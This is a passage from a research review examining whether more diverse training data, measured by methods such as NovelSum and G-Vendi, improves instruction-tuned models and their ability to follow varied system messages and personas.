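Usually it does, when the datasets are the same size and similar in quality. Researchers have trained hundreds of models on datasets that differ in diversity, and the more diverse datasets generally produced better models. The strength of the link depends on the diversity measure and on whether it covers the requests or the responses. Most of these experiments concern instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of requests and good responses. They used general requests, math problems and logic tasks, and tested helpfulness or accuracy, not steerability.

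### Varying topics, tags and tokens

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, collected 117,000 instructions from public datasets. To keep quality even, they discarded the original responses and had one large model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write new ones. They then built sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and controlled variety at three levels:

- **Topic.** They clustered the texts' embeddings into about 2,000 groups and changed how many groups a set drew on.
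- **Tag.** A language model labeled each text with several tags, such as "Spelling and Grammar Check". Merging similar tags left about 5,000, and the researchers changed how many a set included.
- **Token.** Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The researchers changed how many different tokens a set contained, counting only those that occurred 10 to 500 times in the source. More common tokens carry little meaning, and rarer ones are mostly names and typos.

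They did this separately for instructions and responses, and trained Llama-2-7B on about seven sets per series, from the least to the most varied that each method could produce. A model judge compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means that the two did equally well. The table gives the slope of the line fitted to each series, as the change in score between the least and the most varied set:

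| Part varied | Level | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Topic | 2.37 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Instructions | Tag | 4.93 | 3.75 | 2.07 |
| Instructions | Token | −5.45 | −2.83 | −1.80 |
| Responses | Topic | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Responses | Tag | 3.61 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Responses | Token | 5.35 | 6.68 | 10.06 |

More varied topics and tags helped a little, in both the instructions and the responses. More varied tokens lowered scores when they were in the instructions and raised them when they were in the responses.

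The slopes are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues defined 0% and 100% diversity separately for each method. A steep slope may mean that that kind of variety matters more, or only that the method could produce a wider range of it. The slopes for instructions shrink as the sets grow, perhaps because a set of 30,000 already includes a quarter of the source and leaves less room for choice. This doesn't explain the slope for response tokens, which nearly doubled.

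### Why responses and instructions differ

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how instruction tuning works. The model takes the instruction as input, but training adjusts it only for errors in predicting the response. Varied response tokens therefore give it more varied targets, which should make it less likely to memorize a few patterns. Varied instruction tokens don't necessarily mean varied requests. Li and colleagues also suggest that a model needs to see the same instruction wording repeatedly to learn what it means, and that greater variety reduces this repetition. They did not test this second explanation separately.

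The measures Li and colleagues computed on the finished sets are mostly consistent with this account. The entropy of the response tokens correlated with the score at 0.58 for sets of 10,000, 0.62 for 20,000 and 0.76 for 30,000. For instruction tokens, the correlations were 0.04, 0.13 and 0.25. The best predictor among the instruction measures was Self-BLEU, at 0.42. Li and colleagues read this as support for varied instructions, so they presumably reversed the sign of the correlation, since a high Self-BLEU means more repetition.

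Response length predicted the score better than any diversity measure, with a correlation of 0.73. This is a problem for the token result, because the selection method first picks the examples that add the most unseen tokens, then ranks the rest by a sum over their tokens, and both steps favor long texts. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with responses of about 500 tokens each, and the relationship between diversity and score held. They ran this check only for responses, so some of the harm from varied instruction tokens could come from a preference for long, unusual instructions, such as those with pasted documents.

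When the researchers counted whole words instead of tokens, the benefit of varied responses mostly disappeared. They argue that words don't match the units in which the model learns. But that doesn't easily explain why scores still rose, though less steadily, when they selected examples with Llama-2's tokens and trained Llama-3-8B, which splits text differently. The benefit may be real but depend on details of the method that nobody has identified.

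System messages in a persona pool are inputs, like instructions. If the result carries over, the wording of the messages matters less than how much the responses written for them differ, so a builder should not measure the messages alone.

### NovelSum: distance and density

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared existing diversity measures by how well they predicted training results. From a source of about 396,000 examples, they built 53 sets of 10,000 with several published selection methods, random draws and deliberate duplication. They trained Llama-3-8B on the sets and combined its scores on two benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval, both judged by GPT-4. They then repeated the work on 25 sets with Qwen-2.5-7B. These are the correlations with performance, averaged over two kinds of correlation coefficient:

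| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location (how close each source example is to a selected one) | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Sum of pairwise cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi Score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Evenness across 1,000 clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Cluster Inertia (spread within clusters) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

NovelSum is their own measure. It gives each example a novelty score and adds the scores up:

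novelty of example i = Σⱼ (1 / rank of j) × √(density around j) × (distance from i to j)

The rank is 1 for i's nearest neighbor, 2 for the next nearest, and so on, so nearby examples count most. This corrects the main fault of average distance, which ranks the two piles above the even spread in the example of four texts on a line. With the rank weights and no density term, the piles score 3.33 and the even spread scores 3.44.

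The density term is 1 divided by the total distance from j to its ten nearest neighbors in the full source. If those distances add up to 1 for an example in a crowded region and 4 for one in a sparse region, the square root makes distances to the crowded example count twice as much as distances to the sparse one. Yang, Nan and colleagues included the term because math and code examples lie close together in embedding space, but a model can learn quite different things from them.

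That reasoning may not suit personas. If a source pool contains ten thousand near-identical software engineers, the density term gives distances to them extra weight, on the assumption that dense regions are more informative. If the source contains exact copies, the density can become infinite. A builder would have to remove duplicates first, then decide whether the personas in a crowded region really differ or repeat a character the generator tends to produce.

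### How much to trust the 0.97

Twenty-four of the Llama runs used duplicated sets, in which Yang, Nan and colleagues repeated between 1 and 5,000 distinct examples until the set reached 10,000. Nobody would train on one example repeated 10,000 times, and such sets widen the range of both diversity and performance, which tends to raise correlations. The duplicated sets are also useful for finding measures that fail to detect repetition. The type-token ratio, which the researchers averaged over individual examples, was highest for the set made from a single example.

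A builder is more likely to choose between several reasonable training sets. The paper reports averages for five methods that selected from the whole source, including random selection. For Llama, the rank correlation between these methods' diversity and their performance is 0.9 when diversity is measured by NovelSum and 0.1 when it is measured by the Vendi Score. For Qwen, the correlations are 0.7 for NovelSum and 0.9 for the Vendi Score. Five methods are too few to settle which measure is the better guide, and neither measure did better for both models.

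NovelSum's correlation also depends on its settings. Without the density term, the correlation on Llama falls from 0.97 to 0.91. Using the density itself instead of its square root lowers the correlation to 0.76, below several older measures. The researchers appear to have compared these settings on the same sets they used to judge the measure, so the Qwen result is the better estimate of how NovelSum would do elsewhere.

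The measure has also been used to choose data, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. NovelSelect repeatedly adds the example with the highest novelty. A model trained on its 10,000 picks scored 6.47 on MT-bench and 78.07 on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs, compared with 6.18 and 75.47 for random picks. However, the selected set also had the highest pairwise distance, Cluster Inertia and Vendi Score of any set in the study, so the older measures would also have ranked this set first.

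### Measuring what the model would learn

NovelSum and the Vendi Score on embeddings compare the content of texts. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead compares how training on each text would change a model. Its measure, G-Vendi, applies the Vendi Score to gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, each measuring how sensitive the model's error on that example is to that parameter. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters to reduce the error.

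The argument for gradients starts with one small training step on example z. The resulting improvement on some test example z′ is approximately

improvement on z′ ≈ step size × (gradient of z · gradient of z′)

The dot denotes a dot product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. So training on z helps with z′ when both would change the model in similar ways, whether or not the texts resemble each other. If a developer doesn't know what the test examples will be, a sensible choice is a training set whose gradients point in many directions.

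To compute G-Vendi, Jung and colleagues use a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with no extra training. For each example they:

1. Calculate the gradient of the response's log-probability given the input.
2. Scale it to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. Shrink it to 1,024 numbers by multiplying it by a random table of 1s and −1s, which roughly preserves the similarities.
4. Apply the Vendi Score to the results.

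The gradient depends on the response given the input, so the same response after two different system messages would yield two different gradients. This could make G-Vendi better than text embeddings at separating messages with opposite values, since such messages should lead to different responses. Nobody appears to have tested G-Vendi on a pool of them.

G-Vendi may also have a weakness here, because gradients can oppose each other and the Vendi Score treats exact opposites as duplicates. Four examples that push a model north, south, east and west score 2, the same as a set with only north and east. Under the formula for improvement, an opposite push does harm, but the score counts that direction as covered.

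### Three hundred training sets

To test the measure, Jung and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generate 1.5 million math problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They drew 300 sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples from this data. Random draws would all have had similar diversity, so they also drew sets that favored sparse clusters and sets that kept adding near neighbors of examples already chosen.

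They trained a small model on each set, Llama-3.2-1B for math and DeBERTa-v3-large for NLI, and tested it on seven benchmarks that differed from the data used to seed the generation. The rank correlations with performance were:

| Measure | Math | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unpredictable the text is) | −0.63 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
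| Vendi Score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of required math skills | 0.81 | not measured |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |

G-Vendi predicted performance best on both tasks, even though the embedding model was 14 times larger than the model that supplied G-Vendi's gradients. The older measures were still decent predictors, and on NLI the ordinary Vendi Score was only 0.05 behind.

The entropy of two-word sequences predicted performance fairly well, whereas the NovelSum study had a negative result for the type-token ratio. This may be because Jung and colleagues measured word statistics over the whole set, as Li and colleagues did with token entropy, while the NovelSum study averaged the ratio over single examples, which misses repetition between them.

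Some sets of 10,000 varied examples gave better results on the unseen benchmarks than less varied sets of 100,000. On test questions similar to the seed data, however, size mattered more, and diversity beyond a fairly low level didn't reliably help. Changing the model that supplies the gradients made little difference as long as it was instruction-tuned. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the correlation for math sets of 10,000 was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for a base model.

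G-Vendi also depends on the number of examples. In another of their experiments, sets drawn from one source scored 63 at 10,000 examples and 104 at 50,000. This is consistent with the sample-size effect that Farnia and colleagues proved for the Vendi Score.

### When more personas don't help

In one experiment, Jung and colleagues generated two collections of 100,000 math problems with Ge and colleagues' persona prompts, adding example problems for the model to imitate. DiverseReason used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, while DiversePersona used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas.

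| | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, 10,000 problems | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| G-Vendi, 10,000 problems | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi Score on embeddings, 10,000 problems | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Performance, 50,000 problems | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| G-Vendi, 50,000 problems | 103.6 | 87.9 |
| Vendi Score on embeddings, 50,000 problems | 30.8 | 31.2 |

G-Vendi ranked the two collections correctly at both sizes. The embedding score ranked the worse collection higher at 10,000 problems. At 50,000, its values for the two collections differed by no more than the variation between runs, even though performance differed by 21 points.

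This shows that variety in the imagined author didn't make up for a lack of variety in the reasoning, but not that personas are useless, since DiversePersona had a hundred times fewer problems to imitate. A separate test supports this reading. With fewer than 5,000 problems, prompting with personas from Persona Hub gave better models than prompting with examples alone or using the researchers' own method. The advantage faded as the number of problems grew, and by 50,000 to 100,000 the result was about the same as without personas.

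Their own method, Prismatic Synthesis, groups the existing examples by gradient, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall in sparsely filled groups. Models trained on its output were still improving where the other two approaches had leveled off. The researchers scaled it to a million math problems, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.3% over seven benchmarks, against 72.8% for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same size. The two models' training data differs in many ways besides diversity, so the comparison with persona prompting is better evidence for the method.

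### Limits of the correlations

All three studies removed differences in quality before measuring diversity. Li and colleagues had one model rewrite the responses; Yang, Nan and colleagues drew nearly all their sets from one filtered source; and Jung and colleagues generated everything with the same pipeline. This is the right way to isolate the effect of diversity, but the correlations therefore don't apply to a choice between pools from different generators. Jung and colleagues state this limit for G-Vendi.

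The sets also span an artificially wide range of diversity. The researchers built some to be as narrow as their methods allowed, and a measure can correlate highly with performance by distinguishing these from the rest. A builder comparing two versions of a pool, both made with some care, will see a much smaller difference.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in the Llama and Qwen families, and results differ between the two. In the NovelSum study, a method that rejects any example too similar to those already chosen did worse than random selection with Llama but clearly better with Qwen. Li and colleagues also tested a larger model, Llama-2-70B, and found the same pattern for response tokens at one dataset size.

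Two of the studies rely on language models to judge general helpfulness. Li and colleagues used the same model to write the training responses and to judge the results, so it may have favored answers in its own style. When they compared it with GPT-4 Turbo on 500 judgments, the two gave opposite verdicts in 8%. GPT-4o and another judge showed the same trend for response tokens, as did two benchmarks with objective scoring. These checks make it unlikely that the results are purely an artifact of the judging. However, the benchmarks contain ordinary requests, so a model could do well on them while giving every user much the same advice.

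### Evidence from 2026

No study seems to have repeated the NovelSum or G-Vendi correlations on new data. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) applied G-Vendi, the measure from *Prismatic Synthesis*, to benchmark questions and confirmed that it detects exact duplicates, as did most of the other measures tested.

*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) compared French language models pretrained on either diverse or randomly selected text. The diverse text helped only when the pretrained model was frozen and a small classifier was trained on top of it. The advantage disappeared when the whole model was trained further on each task. Later training may therefore hide a benefit of diverse pretraining data, though these models were not the kind that follow system messages.

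*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) is the closest follow-up on gradients. Developers often select synthetic data by estimating the value of each example separately. Jiao and Xiong built groups of examples with nearly identical average scores, then measured how much training on each group changed the model's error. The effect varied widely between groups. The gap between a group's average score and its measured effect tended to be larger when the group's gradients were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63. The correlation was at most 0.48 for the Vendi Score and 0.57 for compression ratio, and both were less consistent.

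This supports the idea that gradients reflect something about learning that text measures miss, but the gap is not the same as performance. The gap arises partly because examples that pull a model in different directions can cancel out. In the compass example, the four pushes average to zero, while north and east together still move the model northeast. Jiao and Xiong's measure of gradient spread gives the first set 1.0 and the second 0.5, while G-Vendi gives both a score of 2. High gradient diversity can therefore mean broad coverage or conflicting lessons, and a pool built to teach opposing values could have a lot of both.

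They also found that the choice of benchmark can hide the effect of data selection. With groups of 5,120 examples, selecting by measured group value improved a small model's accuracy on tasks that require writing an answer by 16.9% over its starting point, compared with 4.7% for random selection. On multiple-choice tasks, all the selection methods gained about 4% to 5%. Most of the 16.9% gain came from one reading-comprehension benchmark, SQuAD, and the advantage over random selection shrank to about two points with groups of 10,240.

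## Does a more varied set of system messages teach a model to follow new ones?

Training on many different system messages makes a model better at following new ones than training on a few generic messages. It is much less clear that a varied pool beats a narrower pool of the same size, which is what a builder choosing between two pools needs to know. The closest experiments change several things at once, or test the model on messages written the same way as the training ones. Most also use small models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters).

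### Janus

In 2024, Lee and colleagues trained Janus from the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 on the 196,956 examples in Multifaceted Collection. To test it, they built Multifaceted Bench, which pairs each of 315 requests from five existing benchmarks with three new system messages. They dropped 24 faulty items, which left 921. GPT-4 Turbo scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four preferences in the system message for that item.

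They also ran three standard tests of helpfulness on ordinary requests. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model judge prefers the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. MT-Bench is scored out of 10 and Arena-Hard out of 100.

| Model | New system messages | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 | 17.1 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 | 22.9 | 7.6 | 17.9 |
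| Janus 7B | 4.17 | 26.9 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 4.10 | 30.2 | 9.2 | 37.9 |

Janus did slightly better than GPT-4 on the new system messages and better than the other two small models on everything. Lee and colleagues had expected that training a model to adapt to individuals might make it less helpful in general, but they found that it became more helpful.

People mostly agreed with the judge. Student evaluators found Janus's answer better, or both answers good, in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4. But they also saw GPT-4 Turbo's reference answer and scoring rubric, so their judgments aren't fully independent of the model that wrote Janus's training data.

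### How much the varied messages added

The comparison with Mistral 7B Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of the pool, because that model was trained on entirely different data. Lee and colleagues ran a better test by training four versions of Janus on the same requests, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the responses for all four. The "standard" messages were the generic defaults of well-known models.

| System messages in training | Responses in training | New system messages | MT-Bench |
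|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Standard | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Written for the varied messages | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Written for the varied messages | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Varied messages with matching responses beat standard messages by 0.30 points. Almost half of that gain appears in the third row, where the model never saw the varied messages. That model trained on three different answers to each request with nothing to explain why they differed, so it can't have learned to follow messages from them. It probably picked up the kind of answer GPT-4 Turbo writes when it is given specific preferences, which the benchmark also uses as a reference. The remaining 0.16 is a better estimate of what the messages themselves taught.

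Adding more messages of the same sort made very little difference. A model trained on one system message per request, a third of the data, scored 4.14, against 4.17 for the full set. Lee and colleagues treat this as evidence that more data helps. But when Kim and colleagues later compared pairs of methods on the same benchmark, most of their 95% confidence intervals extended 0.05 to 0.1 points either way, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be noise. Changing the starting model to Llama 3 8B mattered more, giving an average of about 4.35 when the five parts of the benchmark are weighted by size.

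This result concerns the pool's size, not its diversity. The extra 131,000 messages came from the same generator, preference hierarchy and requests, so they may have added few new kinds of instruction.

### Test messages from the same source

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the benchmark's system messages, reference answers and scoring rubrics. It had written the training data in much the same way, using the same four dimensions of preference. Lee and colleagues intended the test preferences to be new, and checked this by measuring their word overlap with the training set. The average ROUGE-L was 0.17, and the maximum was 0.28.

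Low overlap between the training and test messages rules out copying, but the test messages could still be paraphrases. Any region that the shared hierarchy leaves out is missing from both the training pool and the test. For example, a model could ignore every request to put religious duty first without lowering its score on this benchmark. Janus's score therefore shows that it can follow new messages like those it trained on, but gives little evidence about the regions its pool missed.

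It is also unclear how well the benchmark measures message-following. When Lee and colleagues reran it without the system messages, Janus's and GPT-4 Turbo's scores fell only a little, while Mistral 7B Instruct's fell considerably. They took this to mean that Janus answers well with or without a message. But a model can't follow a message it hasn't received, so most of Janus's score must come from something else, perhaps general quality or preferences that most messages share, such as clarity.

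Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in another way. They graded answers written for one system message with the rubric for a different message on the same request. On a five-point scale, an unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.25 with the right rubric and 3.12 with the wrong one, so its answers fit their own system message 0.13 points better than a different one.

Nine annotators judged 70% of the reference answers to be good, but found that 23.7% answered the request without following the system message. Most of these stayed in the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo wrote Janus's training responses in much the same way, so a similar share of them may have taught the model to disregard the system message.

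In one test outside their own pipeline, Lee and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice opinion and personality questions with the answers of people in the United States and Japan. Fine-tuning moved Janus away from the human answers, but only about half as far as it moved Mistral 7B Instruct. The questions came without personalized system messages, so the test measured the model's default opinions and not its steerability.

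### Training on a mixture of sources

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on system messages that people wrote. They studied guardrails, which are instructions that a model clearly either obeys or breaks, such as "Only respond in English" but not "be funny." They collected 1,850 system messages for training from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where users publish custom assistants. They held out another 14 and based a benchmark on them, with 239 handwritten test cases and 504 meant to distract the model with unrelated tasks.

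The training mixture had about 151,000 examples from eight sources, including 20,000 from Multifaceted Collection. The baseline models were trained on an equal number of examples with generic system messages. Across four base models, the mixture gave modest but consistent improvements on a range of benchmarks. Preference training on about 30,000 more pairs, a third of them from Multifaceted Collection, gave large improvements on some benchmarks. After both steps, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed system messages better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark tested.

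This is good evidence that training on a broad mixture carries over to system messages outside it. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety in the messages, because the mixture also added tool use, attempted attacks, long conversations and refusals. It also doesn't isolate the effect of Multifaceted Collection, which made up 13% of the first stage.

The preference pairs built from real system messages have another problem. GPT-4o wrote the preferred response, Mistral 7B wrote three alternatives, and a third model picked the worst of those as the rejected response. Training on these pairs teaches a model to prefer GPT-4o's answers to a much weaker model's, which only partly overlaps with teaching it to follow the system message. The pairs from Multifaceted Collection avoid this because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both responses.

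Mu and colleagues also tested system messages with 1 to 20 guardrails, and the pass rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek's models approached zero as the number grew. The real messages they collected had 5.1 guardrails on average. The messages in Multifaceted Collection vary widely in content but hardly at all in number of requirements, because Lee and colleagues built each one from exactly four preferences.

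### Guiding a model without retraining it

Kim and colleagues used about 65,000 pairs from Multifaceted Collection in a different way. Their method, SyRuP, leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its choice of each token as it writes. It considers the ten tokens the model rates most likely and picks the one with the highest total:

total = model's own score + 0.05 × learned reward + 2 × contrast

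The learned reward comes from a small network trained on the pairs, which estimates how well a token fits the system message. The contrast is the model's score for the token with the real system message minus its score with a neutral one. It needs no training data, because it simply exaggerates whatever effect the message already has. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the scores on Multifaceted Bench were:

| Method | Score |
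|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 3.25 |
| Learned reward only | 3.43 |
| Contrast only | 3.68 |
| Both (SyRuP) | 3.95 |

The contrast alone did more than the reward learned from 65,000 pairs, although adding the reward to it still gained another 0.27. So much of the ability to follow these messages was already in the model, and the method mainly strengthened it. Mu and colleagues tried a similar contrast on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It helped on every benchmark before their own training but helped little or not at all afterwards, which would make sense if training and contrast strengthen the same ability. If so, having enough examples in which the message clearly changes the answer may matter more for a pool than great variety, though neither group tested this.

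The swapped rubrics also suggest that only part of SyRuP's gain comes from following the system message. With the right rubric, SyRuP beat the unmodified model by 0.70. With a rubric based on someone else's preferences, it still led by 0.46 (3.58 against 3.12), about two-thirds as much. Some of that remaining gain may come from following the message, since different messages for one request can ask for similar things.

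Results are mixed on tests from outside Multifaceted Collection. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow simple rules such as avoiding commas, SyRuP raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 31.5% to 41.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 65.3% to 71.2%. But OPAD, an earlier contrast method that learns nothing from the pairs, did almost as well. The two methods differed by 0 to 3.5 points across three models, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero.

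SyRuP did much better where a user's instructions conflict with the system message over several turns. On that part of IHEval, which tests whether models follow the instructions that take priority, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.5% to 25.0%, while OPAD scored 6.1%. GenARM, another method trained on the same pairs, scored 9.6%. This is the best sign that models can learn something from the pairs beyond their own style of message, though the three methods differ in more than how they use the data.

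### Changing the variety and keeping the size

None of those experiments varies only the diversity of the training prompts. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) does, though with puzzles instead of personas. One is Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets by moving up, down, left or right. The other is a card game in which the player must write an equation equal to 24, and the prompt states what the face cards are worth.

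In the fixed version of the training data, the prompt always gave the same instructions. In the varied Sokoban version, each example replaced the four commands with random words and explained what they meant. The card game varied the stated value of the face cards. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Fixed prompts | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, as in training | 0.98 | 0.91 |
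| Letters as commands | 0 | 0.92 |
| Numbers as commands | 0 | 0.89 |
| Mixed symbols as commands | 0 | 0.84 |
| Larger grid | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Two boxes | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Card game, as in training | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Face cards worth 5 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Face cards worth 12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The model trained on fixed prompts learned to ignore the instructions. To confirm this, Lin and colleagues told the models to answer with numbers but scored them as if the commands were still "up" and "down". The model trained on fixed prompts succeeded 93% of the time because it kept using the old words, while the model trained on varied prompts scored zero because it answered with numbers as instructed.

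But the benefit was narrow. Varying the commands made the model read new commands, but it didn't help with larger grids or extra boxes. Varying the value of the face cards helped when they were worth 5, a number the model could already use, but not when they were worth 12, which never appeared in training. Training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers raised success with cards worth 12 to 0.85, even without varied prompts.

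If the same thing happens with system messages, a model will learn to respond to the parts that vary across the pool and may ignore the parts that don't. Every message in Multifaceted Collection includes a harmlessness preference, and nearly all of these favor care, accuracy and respect. A model trained on it might respond well to requests about tone but barely change when asked to be less cautious. Janus's results can't show whether this happens, because the harmlessness preferences in the benchmark are just as uniform.

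The puzzles are very different from personas. A program can check their answers, and a model that gets the instruction wrong is certain to fail. Two people with different values can often accept the same advice, so a model loses much less by ignoring a value message. Lin and colleagues compared fixed prompts with varied ones and tested nothing in between, so the results don't show whether moderate variety would have been enough. They also reported the training checkpoint with the best average on these same tests, which probably raises every method's scores a little.

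### Pairs that differ in the wrong way

A varied pool can teach a model little about values if the two responses in each training pair express the same ones. The reason lies in how preference training works. Kim and colleagues' reward network, for example, minimizes

loss = −ln σ(R⁺ − R⁻)

where R⁺ and R⁻ are the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses, and σ converts their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward has two parts, one for how personal a response is (p) and one for how strongly it expresses tradition (t), with weights a and b:

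R = a·p + b·t

The training signal for the weight on tradition is then

change in b ∝ (1 − σ(R⁺ − R⁻)) × (t⁺ − t⁻)

If both responses express tradition equally, t⁺ − t⁻ is zero and the weight doesn't move, however many such pairs the data contains. If the preferred response scores 0.9 on tradition and the rejected one 0.1, and the model has no preference between them yet, the signal is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. A real model has no separate weight for tradition, but it too learns only from what differs between the two responses.

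In one preference pair that Kim and colleagues print from Multifaceted Collection, a parent wants ideas for notes to put in a child's lunchbox, and the system message asks for playful notes built around the child's favorite characters and hobbies. The preferred response offers a note for a young astronaut and another for an aspiring superhero. The rejected response, written for a different system message, offers affirmations and a reminder to be kind. Both are affectionate, encouraging and wholesome, so training on the pair teaches a model to personalize its answers, which is useful, but teaches it almost nothing about what people value.

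This is probably common in Multifaceted Collection. The two responses in a pair can express opposing values only if their system messages do, and Lee and colleagues' check of word overlap doesn't show that they do. Agarwal and colleagues' PLURAL dataset comes closer to what value training needs, because one response in each pair fits the respondent's survey answers and the other contradicts them.

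Lee and colleagues found that a reward model trained on their pairs could favor responses that simply paraphrased the system message. They prevented this by training it further on general helpfulness data. Anyone measuring steerability should check for the same problem, since an answer may announce a commitment to tradition and then give the same advice as any other.

Builders can check for value contrast before training by having a labeling model score both responses in each pair on a list of values, then averaging the gap for each value. If the average gap on tradition is near zero, preference training won't teach a model much about tradition, even if the pool has thousands of distinct messages.

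### Could learning about some personas carry over to others?

If a model uses the same internal mechanisms for all personas' preferences, training on some values might improve its handling of others, and gaps in a pool would matter less. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports partial evidence of such sharing.

They gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks, recorded which it chose to complete, and used the choices to compute a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks. With the model in its default assistant role, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict the scores. They then applied the probe while the model played six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an openly cruel man called Damien Kross.

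The probe predicted all six personas' preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did, which suggests it had learned more than what the assistant likes. For the cruel persona, the assistant's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the persona's, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24. Adding the probe's direction to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the other also changed which task the model picked. Across the six personas, the chance of picking the favored task rose from about 5% with the strongest push against it to about 95% with the strongest push toward it.

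So the model seems to represent "what I would choose" in a partly shared way across the characters it plays. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, though, and Gilg and colleagues conclude that the personas don't all use exactly the same mechanism. The experiment also differs from training on a pool, because the probe reads preferences that the model already shows when prompted, and the persona descriptions explicitly state which kinds of task each character enjoys. It doesn't test whether training a model to serve people who value achievement would make it better at serving people who value tradition.

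### What a direct test would have to control

A direct test would train the same model on several pools of equal size but different measured diversity, then test how well each version follows messages about values that none of the pools included. The three experiments that come nearest each miss some of this:

| | Lee and colleagues | Mu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Varied or standard messages | Mixed sources or generic messages | Varied or fixed prompts |
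| Equal number of examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same source of responses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Levels of diversity compared | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test on values missing from training | No | No | No |

Equal size is the easiest condition to meet, but the pools need equal numbers of distinct requests as well as messages. A pool with three messages for each of 20,000 requests and a pool with one message for each of 60,000 requests both have 60,000 examples, but the second has more varied requests. Using the same requests in every pool avoids this difference.

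The effect of response length is harder to rule out. Kim and colleagues estimated that each extra 100 words raised the judge's score by about 0.11 points, nearly four times the difference between Janus and the version trained on a third of the data. Janus's answers were longer on average than those of Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Controlling for length can also widen a gap between models. GenARM's answers averaged 395 words and SyRuP's 318, and adjusting for length increased SyRuP's lead from 0.21 to 0.29.

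Response quality can differ between pools even when the same model writes all the responses, because unusual system messages are harder to follow. If GPT-4 Turbo ignores its system message about a quarter of the time overall, it may do so more often when the message asks for something it rarely does. The most varied pool would then contain more bad examples than the others, which could cancel out a real benefit of diversity. Checking the responses and replacing the failures before training would reduce this.

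When the same generator writes both the pool and the test messages, the test misses the gaps that matter most, as happened with Janus. People should write at least some of the test messages, or the builder should take them from real system messages, as Mu and colleagues did. To test how a model handles new values, the builder could remove every message that ranks tradition highly from all of the pools, then test only on messages of that kind. The builder should report results for several such values separately, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that models served some value groups much better than others.

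Scores from a model judge need the most care when the same model wrote the training responses. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their judge, then repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-V3 and got the same ranking of five methods, but both judges used rubrics and reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. They also had people compare 40 pairs of answers, in all of which the judge had preferred SyRuP to GenARM. People who picked a winner agreed with the judge 69.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that this supports the judge's verdicts on those pairs but doesn't estimate how often people would prefer SyRuP in general.

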